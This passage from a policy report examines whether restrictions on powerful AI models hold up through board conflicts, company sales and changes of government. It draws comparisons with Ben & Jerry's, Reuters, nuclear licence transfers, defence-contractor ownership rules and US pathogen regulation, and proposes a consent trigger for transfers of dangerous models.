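The nonprofit's control has strengthened at times as well as weakened. It was about to lose control in December 2024 but had regained it five months later. The settlement gave the safety committee an explicit power to halt releases, and Christiano's appointment probably made the committee more willing to use it. The attorneys general had a part in each of these changes, either by negotiating with OpenAI or by setting a deadline. This record suggests that a nonprofit can keep control if someone outside the company keeps applying pressure on its behalf, but it gives little reason to think that a nonprofit would do so alone.

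OpenAI argues in its defence that a company without capital cannot build the leading models, and that a nonprofit controlling a minor developer would have little influence over how anyone uses AI. This argument is fair and would justify offering investors a better return, but it does not explain why investors also needed the nonprofit to give up control, as the 2024 plan proposed. OpenAI has continued to raise money since dropping that part of the plan.

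### Anthropic's untested trust

Anthropic has had no public crisis like OpenAI's. Its trust has elected directors and left one seat empty for months, and one trustee has left to join the company's management. In the weeks before the listing, Kahn and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* both described the trust's powers in some detail, but neither mentioned the trust opposing management.

Good relations could explain this, but so could trustees who avoid conflict or disputes that stayed private. loops notes that the trust does not have to make public filings about its agreement. Outsiders might therefore never learn that a trustee had objected to a release and then backed down. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) did include a closing commentary from the trust, but trustees are unlikely to air a serious disagreement in a company's own annual report.

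The makeup of two board committees suggests how a conflict might go. The trust appointed both members of the safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who would probably be the first to learn of a problem and could warn the trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which the trustees must notify before they fill a board seat. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of its board. Amodei cannot veto the trust's choice, but she would hear of it early enough to argue against it.

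If Anthropic's trustees and founders disagreed, employees might side with either. Those who joined for the company's mission might support a trustee who wanted to keep a model like Mythos restricted, or they might trust the founders' judgment more than that of part-time trustees they have never met. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported Altman in 2023, even though OpenAI also had a mission.

### What would settle the dispute

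The clearest test would be a costly refusal to release a model. Suppose OpenAI's committee kept GPT-6 Cyber or a successor from wider release for six months, while a rival sold something similar and investors complained. If the restriction held and the committee's members kept their seats, it would be hard to maintain that formal control always yields. The belief that legal power is decisive would be equally hard to maintain if the committee gave in or the board replaced its members soon afterwards. One case would not settle the question for every company, but it would be stronger evidence than many delays that nobody contested.

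OpenAI could provide some evidence without waiting for a crisis. In its annual report, it could list which releases the committee delayed, for how long, and whether management had already wanted more time. It could also publish its definition of a safety and security decision. Christiano has written that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, two undated delays of unnamed models are weak evidence.

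A stock market listing would also test formal control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Even if they do, it is unclear how the nonprofit would respond if delaying a product lowered the share price, and with it the value of thousands of employees' shares.

The most useful step at Anthropic would be to publish the trust agreement and a record of each time management did not follow the trustees' advice. Trustees might then advise more cautiously, knowing that investors would read the record. Publishing it after a year or two would reduce that problem and still let outsiders see whether the trustees ever disagree with the people they are supposed to oversee.

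## Do restrictions survive the sale of a company?

The disputes at OpenAI were between a nonprofit and people who already worked for the company or had invested in it. A sale brings in an owner who had no part in making a restriction and may want the company for the restricted product. A seller who cares about the restriction can ask the buyer to promise to keep it. A legislature can instead pass a rule that applies to anyone who gains control, even if they promised nothing.

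### DeepMind under Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $600 million in January 2014, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. Press reports at the time and later said the founders had obtained two conditions, that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee the work. A contract signed before the sale reportedly gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google has never said who sat on the board.

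DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence from Google. They wanted the legal structure of a nonprofit, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. Google had bought the laboratory and was still covering its losses. It ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

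In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google also publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had negotiated the 2014 sale, announced the change with another executive. They cited global competition for leadership in AI.

The 2018 pledge covered all of Google, so dropping it did not necessarily breach the 2014 terms. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because the contract is private. The founders had the best claim to enforce those terms, but they had become Google employees, and at least one of them seems to have changed his mind about military work.

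### xAI's two mergers

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, an outsider had to assess each year whether the company was meeting its commitment to benefit society, and xAI had to publish a report. State records show that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes, but the change did not become widely known until the following year.

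The public duty had therefore ended before anyone bought the company. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX had acquired the combined business (Berg (2026), *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Musk controlled both parties to each deal, so there was no independent seller to ask for conditions. According to The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX-xAI Merger* (2026), the second deal used two new companies set up in Nevada, where the law is comparatively friendly to management. xAI also needed a rescue because it had billions of dollars of debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), and a developer in that position has little power to insist on conditions.

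xAI's safety policy had a separate history. The company published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, missed the deadline and published it in August, after the merger with X. One of its tests for release was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as those about biological weapons.

Today xAI has to keep some policy in place because of California law, not the terms of its merger with SpaceX. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and counts the revenue of affiliated companies toward the size threshold, so the merger made it clearer that the law covers xAI. The new owner may still rewrite the framework.

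A company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) can help preserve restrictions during a sale. Delaware directors who sell control of a company must normally seek the best price for shareholders. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) explains that a Delaware court exempted PBC directors from this duty in July 2026. Anthropic's board could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer it trusted to keep Mythos restricted. But the ruling doesn't require directors to prefer such a buyer, and it gives them no control over the buyer after the sale.

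### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got much more detailed promises when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022) submitted to a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, created an 11-member board on which Unilever's American subsidiary chose one director. Seven independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

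Ben & Jerry's board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving advertisements or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that this would damage the brand. Unilever ran the finances and operations. Unilever's chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, said the arrangement was perpetual and that Unilever could not "run out the clock", according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

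The foundation says the board used these powers for two decades, preventing the closure of a factory in Vermont and resisting cheaper ingredients. The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022, arguing that the sale violated the merger agreement. The parties settled that December, and Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority.

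In a second lawsuit, filed in 2024, the board accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and President Trump. Unilever denied this. While the case was pending, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%.

Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's board within weeks of splitting from Unilever in December 2025. It limited directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. It told three more directors to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). By late January, six of the eight directors had left. The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

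In August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". According to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments. The court has not yet decided whether Magnum's rules broke the agreement.

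The main weakness was in who could enforce the promises. Unilever made them to Ben & Jerry's, which it owned after the merger. The agreement let two named directors sue jointly at Unilever's expense, and Food Online (2000) presented this as a guarantee of the social mission. But their right covered matters such as job cuts and the company's living-wage policy, not the board's powers over the mission. Individual directors could sue only over appointments and removals.

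The agreement also bound successors, so Magnum inherited the promises and replaced Unilever as the main defendant. But the people who most wanted to enforce those promises mostly couldn't. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers are asking whether the structure was ever designed to last. Fried and Reiter named their warning to AI investors after this company because they feared guardians whom owners could not control, but in this case the owner prevailed.

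### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters has the longest-lasting protection of the four. In 1941 its newspaper owners adopted principles, the first of which was that Reuters should never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group, or faction". When they floated the company on the stock market in 1984, they gave a single Founders Share to a separate company run by trustees. According to Thomson Reuters, the share let the trustees limit any investor to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution.

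Around the time of the flotation, the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch built a stake above the 15% limit. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold it. This account comes from Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who chaired the trustees from 2013, in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website about Reuters.

A friendly offer was harder to handle. In 2008 the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters for $17 billion, and the Thomson family got about 54% of the votes in the combined company, according to The Baron's *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008). The family was plainly a single interest. Ellemann-Jensen said that the trustees could have refused, but that Reuters was running out of money and another principle required it to remain a leading news business. The trustees agreed on condition that the merged company issue a new Founders Share with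 the same rights and apply the principles to all its staff. Ellemann-Jensen called it "a damned good question" when a Chinese journalist later asked him how anyone could be sure the trustees wouldn't break the first principle again.

According to Thomson Reuters' annual report for 2025, the share now gives the trustees extra votes when an outsider acquires 15% of the voting shares or tries to gain control of 30%. Those votes are generally enough to cancel out the outsider's. The Thomson family's holding company, which owns about 70% of the common shares, is exempt while the family controls it. Thomson Reuters also needs the trustees' written consent to sell the news agency. The Baron (2013) reported that Ellemann-Jensen expected the trustees to block such a sale.

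The trustees have also agreed to narrow the principles. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to the investment firm Blackstone. The trustees let Thomson Reuters change two principles to refer to Reuters rather than the whole group, according to The Baron (2018). This left less of the business under those two principles. A company spokesman said the principles had already had several "sensible adjustments" since 1941.

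| Company | Form of protection | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Private contract with the buyer | Chiefly the founders, by then Google employees | No independent oversight; Google's weapons pledge dropped |
| xAI | Benefit status, own safety policy | Chiefly shareholders, led by Musk | Status gone before the mergers; state law requires a policy |
| Ben & Jerry's | Merger agreement | Mostly the company that the buyer owned | Independent directors gone after 25 years |
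| Reuters | Share with special votes | Outside trustees | Share still in force; first principle set aside in 2008 |

The Reuters trustees had two advantages over the directors of Ben & Jerry's. They held a share in the parent company, while the Ben & Jerry's board sat in a subsidiary whose owner could rewrite the by-laws. They could also outvote a hostile investor without first persuading a judge that they had a right to sue. New trustees are nominated by a committee that includes two people appointed after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, so owners do not choose the trustees who oversee them.

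Anthropic's trust also holds its share in the top company, but it would lose that position if a buyer put a new parent company above Anthropic without giving the trust a share in it. The trust's directors would have to demand that share before approving a merger, as the Reuters trustees did. Four well-known cases can't show how often such promises fail, because the ones buyers keep rarely make the news. But the cases suggest that a promise offers little protection if the buyer comes to own or employ the people who could enforce it.

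### Nuclear reactor licences

In the United States, section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to transfer a reactor licence, "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC must first obtain full information and find that the transfer complies with the act, rather than rely on the buyer's promise (U.S. Code, *Title 42*).

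The word "indirectly" means that a buyer cannot avoid review by purchasing the company that holds the licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts even placing a new holding company above an existing licensee as a transfer. A merger like the one between SpaceX and xAI would therefore need consent, even though the same man controlled both companies.

The word "involuntarily" covers insolvency, where share classes and golden shares are weak. Lenders may take a mortgage over a reactor if the NRC agrees, but courts enforce their rights subject to the NRC's safety and security rules. When FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania, went bankrupt in 2018, its creditors could take over the business only after the NRC approved the licence transfers, which took until the end of 2019. An AI developer's lenders would not want to wait that long, because a model loses most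 of its value in that time.

An applicant seeking to transfer a nuclear plant's licence must explain the purpose of the transfer and show that the new licensee is qualified. In practice, the regulator's staff mostly check whether the new licensee can pay to run the plant and eventually dismantle it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *License Transfers & Mergers*. They do not need to predict whether the new owner will be as careful as the old one, because the safety rules stay the same and inspectors keep visiting. Requiring the regulator's consent works because the licence already contains detailed duties. A similar rule for AI would achieve little if the developer had no legal duty to vet users.

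The act also banned foreign companies from controlling a reactor licensee. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, the ban ended a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner withdrew and left the French company EDF as the only applicant. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024, and under an NRC rule that took effect in July 2026, companies from 37 countries may own up to 100% of a reactor. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the NRC must still find that each foreign owner poses no threat to security or public safety. Congress has changed which owners are acceptable, but after 72 years every new owner still needs consent.

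### Foreign owners of defence contractors

The US Defense Department has to deal with owners it does not fully trust. A company needs a facility clearance to work on classified contracts, and it normally cannot get one while a foreign owner could influence that work. The department allows foreign ownership but requires arrangements that take more power from the owner as the risk rises. Three of these arrangements apply to owners with effective control.

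| Arrangement | What the foreign owner keeps | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Special security agreement | Some board seats, outnumbered by cleared American outsiders | Extra approval for the most sensitive kinds, with exceptions for some allies |
| Proxy agreement | The shares and profits; cleared Americans cast the votes | As for an American-owned company |
| Voting trust | The profits; cleared Americans hold legal title to the shares | As for an American-owned company |

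Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner may still have a say in a few major decisions, such as selling or dissolving the company. It has no say in ordinary business and cannot see classified material. The government must approve the proxy holders or trustees, and it reviews each company's compliance every year. The American subsidiary of Britain's BAE Systems, a major Pentagon supplier, instead works under a special security agreement.

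The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a role similar to that of proxy holders, but no government protected their position. If the foreign owner of a defence contractor invented a term limit to force out the company's proxy holders, the department could suspend the company's security clearance, and the company would lose its classified work.

An AI version could let a buyer own Anthropic and collect its profits while cleared outsiders decided who may use Mythos. A defence contractor complies because it can't survive without classified contracts, but an AI developer earns most of its money from ordinary customers and might give up the government's business instead. The law would therefore need a stronger penalty, such as a ban on offering the model at all.

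### Conditions on foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. It can also review some minority investments in companies with critical technology. The committee can approve a deal with conditions, which it usually writes into an agreement with the buyer. It can require, for example, that only Americans handle certain data, that the company appoint a security director the government approves, or that an outside monitor report on compliance. If conditions aren't enough, the president can block the purchase or order the buyer to sell. The U.S. government got its golden share in U.S. Steel through this process.

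The conditions remain legally binding after the sale. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest owner is German. T-Mobile had agreed to security terms for its merger with Sprint, then failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. The committee can also act years after a deal if nobody notified it. It made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had begun buying in 2016.

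CFIUS reviews only foreign investors, so it could not intervene if an American company bought Anthropic and opened Mythos to everyone. It also has little power over deals that only license technology. An early version of the 2018 law that expanded its powers would have covered technology shared with foreign partners through joint ventures and similar deals. Congress removed that provision after businesses objected, and left such transfers to export controls.

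### The sale of USEC

A government can also create the problem by selling a company that carries out a security task. In 1998 the United States privatised USEC, its uranium enrichment company, for about $1.9 billion. USEC was also the government's agent for buying fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons-grade uranium under a 1993 agreement with Russia. Each delivery made it harder for anyone to turn that material back into bombs. But the Russian fuel competed with the output of USEC's own plants, so the company had a commercial reason to buy less of it.

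The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had advised President Clinton, warned about this conflict before the sale, and it appeared quickly. The transfer of government uranium stocks to USEC contributed to a fall in uranium prices. The fall put the Russian deliveries at risk, and Congress provided $325 million to keep the agreement going. In 1999 USEC complained that it was losing money on the purchases, asked for about $200 million in federal aid and considered resigning as agent. It stayed on as agent even though it did not get the money.

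USEC had also agreed to keep both of its enrichment plants open until 2005, but the terms released it if its credit rating fell far enough. The rating fell in 2000, and the company closed its Ohio plant in 2001. An exemption for financial trouble frees the owner just when keeping the promise costs the most, though it may look reasonable when lawyers draft it.

The Russian agreement nevertheless succeeded. By the last delivery in 2013, Russia had supplied fuel made from the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads. USEC filed for bankruptcy a few months later. The duty survived privatisation because both governments still wanted it, Congress paid when necessary, and the US government could appoint another agent. Urenco's governments, by contrast, kept a veto over the technology regardless of who owned the shares. A government that relied on a private AI company to restrict a model would need a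 similar veto, or another organisation ready to take over.

### Deals that leave the company behind

All these rules are written for cases where someone acquires a company, its shares or its licence. Since 2024, large technology companies have also used an arrangement in which they pay to license an AI developer's technology and hire its leaders and researchers, while the developer continues under its old owners.

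| Developer | Licensee | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | Both co-founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff |

None of these companies had a model with capabilities like those of Mythos, so the deals transferred no dangerous capability. But they show how someone could get round a restriction on sales. Microsoft did not need a majority of Inflection's shares, and Google did not buy a controlling stake in Windsurf. Days after Google's deal, another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf. A rule that covered only changes of ownership would have applied to Cognition's purchase but not to the departure of the people who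 had built the technology.

A trust or nonprofit would have trouble stopping such a deal if it controlled only the company left behind. A benefit corporation would keep its public purpose but lose most of the staff who could carry it out. The buyer's policies, not the seller's, would govern any copy of the weights that the buyer received.

Competition authorities have begun to treat some deals as mergers even when no company is formally sold. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the core of a business by hiring the team and licensing its intellectual property. The authority then cleared the deal because it saw little harm to competition. It was not responsible for judging whether the new owner would handle the technology safely, but its definition of a merger would also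 suit an access regime.

### A trigger for AI

A statute could combine that definition with the consent rule for reactors. For any model with a dangerous capability, as measured by an outside test, it might require the regulator's written consent before any of the following:

1. **Change of control.** A person gains the power to choose most of the developer's directors, cast most of its votes or decide who may use the model. This includes gaining power through a new parent company or an insolvency.
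2. **Transfer of the model.** A person outside the developer receives the weights, or the right to run or modify the model beyond the developer's own access controls.
3. **Transfer of the team.** A company that pays the developer or its owners for a licence, a waiver or shares also hires a fifth of the staff who trained the model, or any two people who led that work, within 12 months of the payment.

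Separate deals between the same parties within a year would count as one. The recipient would have to accept the existing access conditions in its own name, for the model and any others it derived from that model. A transfer without consent would have no legal effect. Cloud companies could host the weights without a new application if they had already accepted the regulator's security terms.

The clause about leaders matters because a buyer can easily stay below a headcount threshold. The 30 people who left Character.AI were 23% of its staff, just above the threshold of a fifth, but the 40 who left Windsurf were only 16% of its roughly 250 employees. Counting only the staff who trained the model would give a higher percentage, but a buyer could still stop at 19%. The buyer would find it harder to do without the people who knew how the whole system worked.

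The third item is also the easiest to object to. Employees are free to change jobs, and California, where many AI developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. The draft therefore applies only to a deal between the companies, not to employees who resign without one. A rival could still hire the same researchers one at a time without paying the developer. Only a law that covers every developer with the capability, rather than a rule about sales, would apply to the model those researchers built next.

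Startups would object that the review makes them harder to sell, and investors might put less money into them. The regulator could reduce these effects by approving sales within, say, 30 days when the buyer already runs an approved access programme. As with a golden share, though, a lack of response from the regulator should not count as approval, and a developer left waiting could go to court.

The rule would also depend on whether the regulator was willing to refuse a buyer. NRC reviews focus on finances, and CFIUS approves most deals, often without conditions. An AI regulator might approve almost every buyer too, and the conditions it set would then matter far more than the approval itself.

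### What would settle whether such triggers work

No AI developer with a restricted model has yet gone through a review of this kind, so the evidence comes from reactors, defence contractors and telephone companies. These businesses have physical sites that inspectors can visit, or government customers who can leave, and neither feature applies fully to a file of model weights.

The best test of whether a restriction survives would be a sale to a buyer with an obvious commercial reason to loosen it. An outside laboratory could send the same set of prohibited requests to the public product before the sale and again six, 12 and 24 months afterwards. OpenAI's general model completed 1.5% of the requests in the company's own test of this kind. If that figure rose to 20% after a sale without the regulator's approval, the trigger would have failed, even if the new owner had signed every document.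 The laboratory would also need to check a sample of approved users, because an owner could keep the public model strict but approve almost anyone to use the restricted one.

A few successes would be weak evidence that restrictions reliably survive a sale. Even if ten developers were sold and the restrictions held every time, a failure rate of about one in four would still be barely plausible, because at a rate of 26%, ten successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Investigators could learn more from one clear failure than from several successes, particularly if they could tell whether the buyer had defied the restriction, found a way round it or obtained consent too easily.

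Regulators should also count the deals that never reached them. If licence payments became rarer while whole teams kept moving to the same few companies, buyers would probably be avoiding the third item. Insolvency would be the hardest test, because lenders would want the highest price quickly, and the highest bidder might plan to sell the model to everyone.

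## Do domestic restrictions survive a change of government?

Even a law that binds every buyer of an AI company depends on the government to apply it. The United States has dropped or changed several AI rules since 2025, and its older controls on pathogens and nuclear reactors have been through many more elections. Some of these restrictions came from a president's order, some from a statute, and some from a partly independent agency.

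### What became of President Biden's AI rules

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He needed no vote or hearing. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it, so the reporting duty ended with the order.

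A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department had also issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, the first American export control on weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of its most powerful closed models to most countries, but not to a group of close allies. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

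An agency that wants to withdraw a regulation must normally publish a proposal and consider comments, which can take a year or more. Congress exempted export controls from that procedure so that officials could act quickly against foreign threats, but the exemption also lets an administration remove controls just as quickly. The export control statute itself stayed in force, and in June 2026 the same department used its export powers to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

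The AI Safety Institute had the weakest legal basis of the three but survived. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, without a statute of its own. Its first director left in February 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a turn away from regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. It also became responsible for assessing foreign models and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

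The institute probably survived because the new administration could use it. Its tests helped the government judge both American and Chinese models, and it had few opponents because it could not punish anyone. A government that wants companies to sell more has no similar use for restrictions on what they may sell or export. Legal form therefore explains only part of what happened in 2025.

State AI laws were harder for Trump to undo than Biden's executive order. He could revoke the order himself, but when he turned against the state laws in December 2025, he could only order lawsuits, threaten to withhold grants and ask Congress to override them, according to Morrison Foerster. The federal testing order of June 2026 is no better protected from the next president than Biden's order was.

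### Rules on risky pathogen research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate how a virus might evolve or to design vaccines, but an accident or theft could start an outbreak. Since 2012 the US government has controlled such work mainly through executive policy, which each administration could rewrite.

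| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | Agencies review research they fund on 15 dangerous agents |
| 2014 | Obama | Institutions must review such work too; new funding pauses for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments |
| 2017 | Obama, then Trump | New guidance in January; the pause ends in December and a health department panel reviews the riskiest proposals |
| 2024 | Biden | A single, broader policy, to take effect in May 2025 |
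| May 2025 | Trump | Funding for dangerous experiments stops; officials must replace the 2024 policy |
| July 2026 | Trump | A ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

On 5 May 2025, the day before Biden's policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an order to replace it. Universities had spent a year preparing for Biden's policy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a policy that the government introduced "and then quickly rescinded". Trump's order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a replacement, but they finished more than ten months late.

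The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, and it is stricter than what it replaced. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions on a list of concern.

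Before applying for money, a scientist must state in writing whether the project might fall under the definition. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application. If the work might qualify, a new independent body reviews it and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Each year, the reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was not covered. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

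Nearly all of these powers depend on federal money. An institution that receives federal life sciences funds must also report privately funded work of this kind, but one that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping the research everywhere in the United States would take a statute. The policy exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a listed country or institution takes part. AI developers therefore still mostly decide whether their models may help with such designs.

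Scientists disagree with the government about how clear the new rules are. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office, describes them as one clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are so broad that the policy will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

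Under a National Institutes of Health notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials flagged in 2025 stay paused until the review body exists and agencies have published their guidance. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, though another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027.

No president since 2012 has left the field without any federal oversight. Trump's government lifted a pause in 2017 and imposed a broader one in 2025. But laboratories have had to learn a new set of executive rules every few years, and the gaps between them have lasted for months.

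Frequent rewriting of the rules may also have hidden poor enforcement. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that NIH kept funding gain-of-function experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause that began in 2014. It also reports that the panel created in 2017 never examined that work, reviewed only a handful of other experiments and allowed almost all of them. NIH has denied that the Wuhan experiments met its definition of gain-of-function research. Nobody outside the agency could appeal that interpretation, which is a common weakness of rules that the executive writes for itself.

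### The Select Agent Program

The July 2026 policy replaced four earlier ones but expressly left the Federal Select Agent Program unchanged. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could cause mass harm, such as the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin. In 1996, after a man with extremist ties bought plague bacteria by mail, Congress passed a law to control transfers of such agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to everyone who holds the agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and an agency of the Agriculture Department jointly run the programme.

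A laboratory must register before it may hold a select agent. It lists each agent, the rooms where staff will keep and use it, and the people who will have access. It also names a responsible official who answers to the government. Inspectors check the laboratory's safety and security. A registration lasts at most three years.

Everyone who will have access must also pass an FBI check. Applicants submit fingerprints and personal details, which the FBI compares with criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law bars some groups, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. Approval must be renewed, normally every three years. In a private company, the check also covers anyone who owns half or more of the voting stock.

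A registered laboratory needs government approval to send an agent to another laboratory. Both laboratories fill in a transfer request, and the government approves it only if the recipient is registered for that particular agent. Before a laboratory's ownership or control changes, its responsible official must apply to amend the registration, so a buyer with a majority of the votes also has to pass the FBI check. The programme therefore covers who may use the material, who may hold it and who may own the laboratory that holds it, while the trusted access programmes for AI cover only use.

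Since 2002 the White House has changed party four times, in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and the core of the US select agent programme has stayed the same. The officials in charge work in ordinary departments whose heads the president can dismiss, so independence cannot explain the programme's survival, and *Trump v. Slaughter* did not weaken it. The statute requires officials to review the list of agents every two years, and they can add or drop a pathogen without going back to Congress. An AI law could copy this by fixing the duty to vet users in the statute and letting officials update the list of restricted capabilities.

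The programme has had serious failures. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army laboratory in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. Its staff believed they had killed the samples, which went to nearly 200 laboratories. Registration and FBI checks did not prevent this, because the staff were approved to handle anthrax but used an unreliable method to kill it. A rule can stay in force for years and still protect people poorly if nobody tests whether it works.

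The two sets of pathogen rules are useful to compare because they deal with related dangers, often in the same laboratories, but the comparison is imperfect. An inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed bacterium more easily than a panel can predict whether an experiment will produce something dangerous. Gain-of-function research also became a partisan subject during the Covid-19 pandemic, while the select agent rules attracted little public attention. Rules on AI capabilities involve both identification and prediction, since officials can list a model by name but have to predict what users could do with it.

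### How often agencies and programmes end

Two cases cannot show how much a statute helps in general. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tried to measure this by tracking 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 251 of them (59%) had ended by 1997.

Lewis then estimated what affected an agency's risk of ending in any given year. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. It more than tripled if full control had passed from one party to the other since the agency began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

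His definition of termination matters for access rules. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The AI Safety Institute changed its name and some of its functions but stayed in the same parent agency, so it would count as surviving. But in most of the terminations, the work continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department.

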